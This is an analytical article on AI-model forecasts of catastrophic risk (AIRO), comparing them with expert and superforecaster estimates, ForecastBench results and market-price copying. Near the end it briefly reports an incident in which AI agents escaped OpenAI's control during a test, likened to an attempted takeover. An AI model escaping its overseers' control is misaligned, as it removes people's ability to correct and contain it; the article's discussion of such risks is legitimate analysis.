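The models forecast catastrophes over periods ranging from the next six months to the rest of the century, the chance that AI will permanently disempower humanity, and the total harm from smaller incidents such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. They also forecast how these risks would change if AI became more capable than expected. The table compares the launch figures for a global catastrophe with LEAP's expert medians.

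| Forecast | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, AIRO | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, LEAP experts | | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, AIRO | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| From any cause, LEAP experts | | | 4.2% | 10% |

For 2050, AIRO's median for an AI-caused catastrophe is three times that of LEAP's experts and almost seven times that of LEAP's superforecasters. Most of the risk is too far in the future to check soon. The figures imply a risk of 0.01% in the first year, about 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050, and about half that afterwards. A few years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence against the 2050 forecast.

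The four models' forecasts for 2050 had a median of 6% and ranged from 1.5%, from Opus 5, to 7.5%, from GPT-6 Astra. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two add up to 12%. Neither can be above 7.5%, so neither can be below 4.5%, which puts Opus 5 well below the other three. If a new model that agreed with Opus 5 replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to less than 4%, even with no new evidence about the risk. Readers who want to know whether the risk has changed will need to follow the individual models' forecasts.

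AIRO's thresholds for smaller harms combine deaths with other losses. Its models might forecast, for example, incidents that kill 100,000 people or do $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million. LEAP's question pairs 50 deaths with $100 billion in damage, but at AIRO's rate $100 billion is equivalent to about 45,000 deaths. A cyberattack that cost $20 billion and killed nobody would not count for LEAP, even though its panellists named cyberattacks as one of the most likely causes. Some AI laws use lower thresholds. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper cites thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A question with those thresholds would probably resolve sooner.

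The Institute is fairly cautious about AIRO. It describes automated forecasts as a supplement to human ones, and says that AI's accuracy on short-range questions gives "some basis" for thinking that AI forecasting may now be the best available. It also warns that the forecasts for smaller incidents cover more than deaths.

### Do the models have opinions of their own?

Four language models that give similar answers may all be repeating what people have written. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The models had no web access, and the question had no deadline. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the middle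 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect an average of human writing, shaped by how companies train the models. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of the explanations. AIRO's models can also look up published estimates, including the Institute's own, so their agreement with human experts is weak support for either set of estimates.

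Kauk also found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for the cheapest to about 13% for the most expensive. AIRO uses only the most capable models, so its forecasts may come from the high end of this range. The same model also gave different answers when Kauk repeated the question. About half of the variation in a single run came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest was noise. Small weekly movements on AIRO's dashboard could also be noise, although web research may make its forecasts steadier.

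### The AI forecasters' record

The main evidence for trusting AI forecasters comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI systems against superforecasters. Half of its questions are about data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that superforecasters were still ahead on an earlier version of the test. In July 2026, the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

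The superforecasters had expected this, but not so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a LEAP survey published that February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033. Some superforecasters added that an early win would mean little, because organisers who test enough systems will eventually find one that passes by luck.

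"Indistinguishable" means that the test found no clear difference in accuracy, which does not prove that there is none. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a result at least this favourable to one side would be common if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The Institute acknowledges that the margins of error are wide. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on newer questions.

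Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that comparison worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, though they normally work in teams and update often. It also argues that market questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup require little of the judgment that clients pay for. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the Good Judgment Project's experiments support its point about teams.

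A serious objection to AIRO is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did worse than the market and none did better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, and each would count as better than the market if tested alone.

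Dominus also compared ForecastBench's basic models with and without access to the price. The results below are converted to approximate Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.25 |
| Basic models without the price | 0.235 |
| Basic models with the price | 0.10 |
| Copying the price | 0.085 |

So almost all of these models' accuracy on market questions came from the market prices, which other people had produced. For a catastrophe in 2050, AIRO's models can find published guesses, but no market price with a record of accuracy. They are newer than many of the models in this comparison and can do their own research, so they probably depend less on market prices. How much less still needs to be measured, which ForecastBench could do by giving them search tools while hiding the prices.

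There is some evidence that AI can beat markets. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a startup founder's claim that his system turned $35 into $2 million on a betting exchange in seven months. With fair bets, the chance of growing a stake that much is at most one in 57,000, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the claim is true. But a trading program can profit by reacting to news faster than other people, which wouldn't help it forecast events in 2050.

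AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with human members. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that a system from Preseen came third in spring 2026, and that in late August, with the summer contest still under way, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these to exhibition results because they are not strict head-to-head tests. Good Judgment notes that in Metaculus's quarterly comparisons, its professional forecasters have beaten the AI systems "by a large margin". *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that the studies it reviewed had not ruled out luck or leaked answers as the reason AI appeared to match superforecasters.

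De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount it can read. For one question, Preseen's system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. This helps when the answer is partly in a document, but it helps less with forecasting a catastrophe decades away, where people who have read the same documents still disagree.

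All of these contests score short-range questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody has yet shown that AI forecasters can make good long-range forecasts or good forecasts about AI itself. About a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. AIRO relies on such questions to estimate how AI progress affects risk. Its models' forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 were 1.42 times as high under the condition that AI is more capable in March 2027 than they had predicted. An increase is plausible, but the test results give little reason to trust its size.

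### Do small harms predict large ones?

A forecaster with an excellent record on small AI accidents might still be wrong about catastrophes if the two have different causes. LEAP's panellists most often expected the smaller harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and next most often from military systems. The causes of catastrophe that insider.gr lists are engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, nuclear escalation and an AI that turns against humanity. Only the military causes clearly appear on both lists.

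In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject using accidents that kill many people as a guide to accidents that cause a global catastrophe. Some accidents have a natural limit on their death toll. A faulty autopilot could kill everyone on a plane, but we can't learn anything about events that kill 800 million people from the number of such crashes. Narayanan does not object to forecasting in general. He advises LEAP, and in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* he calls it extremely valuable.

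Suppose instead that AI disasters have no such limit and become rarer with size at a steady rate, which is more favourable to the ladder. A catastrophe would kill about 16 million times as many people as the 50-death event, a little over seven tenfold steps up. About one in 150 events with at least 50 deaths will be a catastrophe if each step makes events half as frequent, but only about one in 2,700 if each step makes them a third as frequent. Researchers would need something like twenty disasters to tell these rates apart, but LEAP's 62% corresponds to an average of about one by 2050.

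Smaller harms are better evidence about catastrophe when both have the same cause. An engineered disease that killed 100,000 people, for example, would be direct evidence about one that could kill a tenth of humanity. But such events are too rare to score. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities. It would take about 250 years without such an epidemic to favour the lower figure over the higher by 20 to 1. The events that happen often enough to test a forecaster therefore tend to have the least in common with catastrophe.

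Deaths may also be the wrong measure of how close an event came to disaster. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano argues that an incident that year, in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's control during a test, unfolded much as an attempted takeover would. The agents did not treat people as obstacles or try to seize power more widely. For someone worried about takeover, the incident could still matter more than an infrastructure failure that killed 50 people, yet it might not reach any of the thresholds for deaths or damage. Choosing questions for their value as cruxes, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did in *Conditional Trees* (2024), would avoid this problem.

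Small disasters could make large ones less likely. Some of LEAP's forecasters expected early accidents to lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, a forecaster who sees an accident kill 50 people should raise their estimate of how dangerous the technology is, but may lower their estimate of catastrophe if governments respond well. A forecaster who expects no response would raise both estimates. Both forecasters could have given the accident the same probability and earned the same score.
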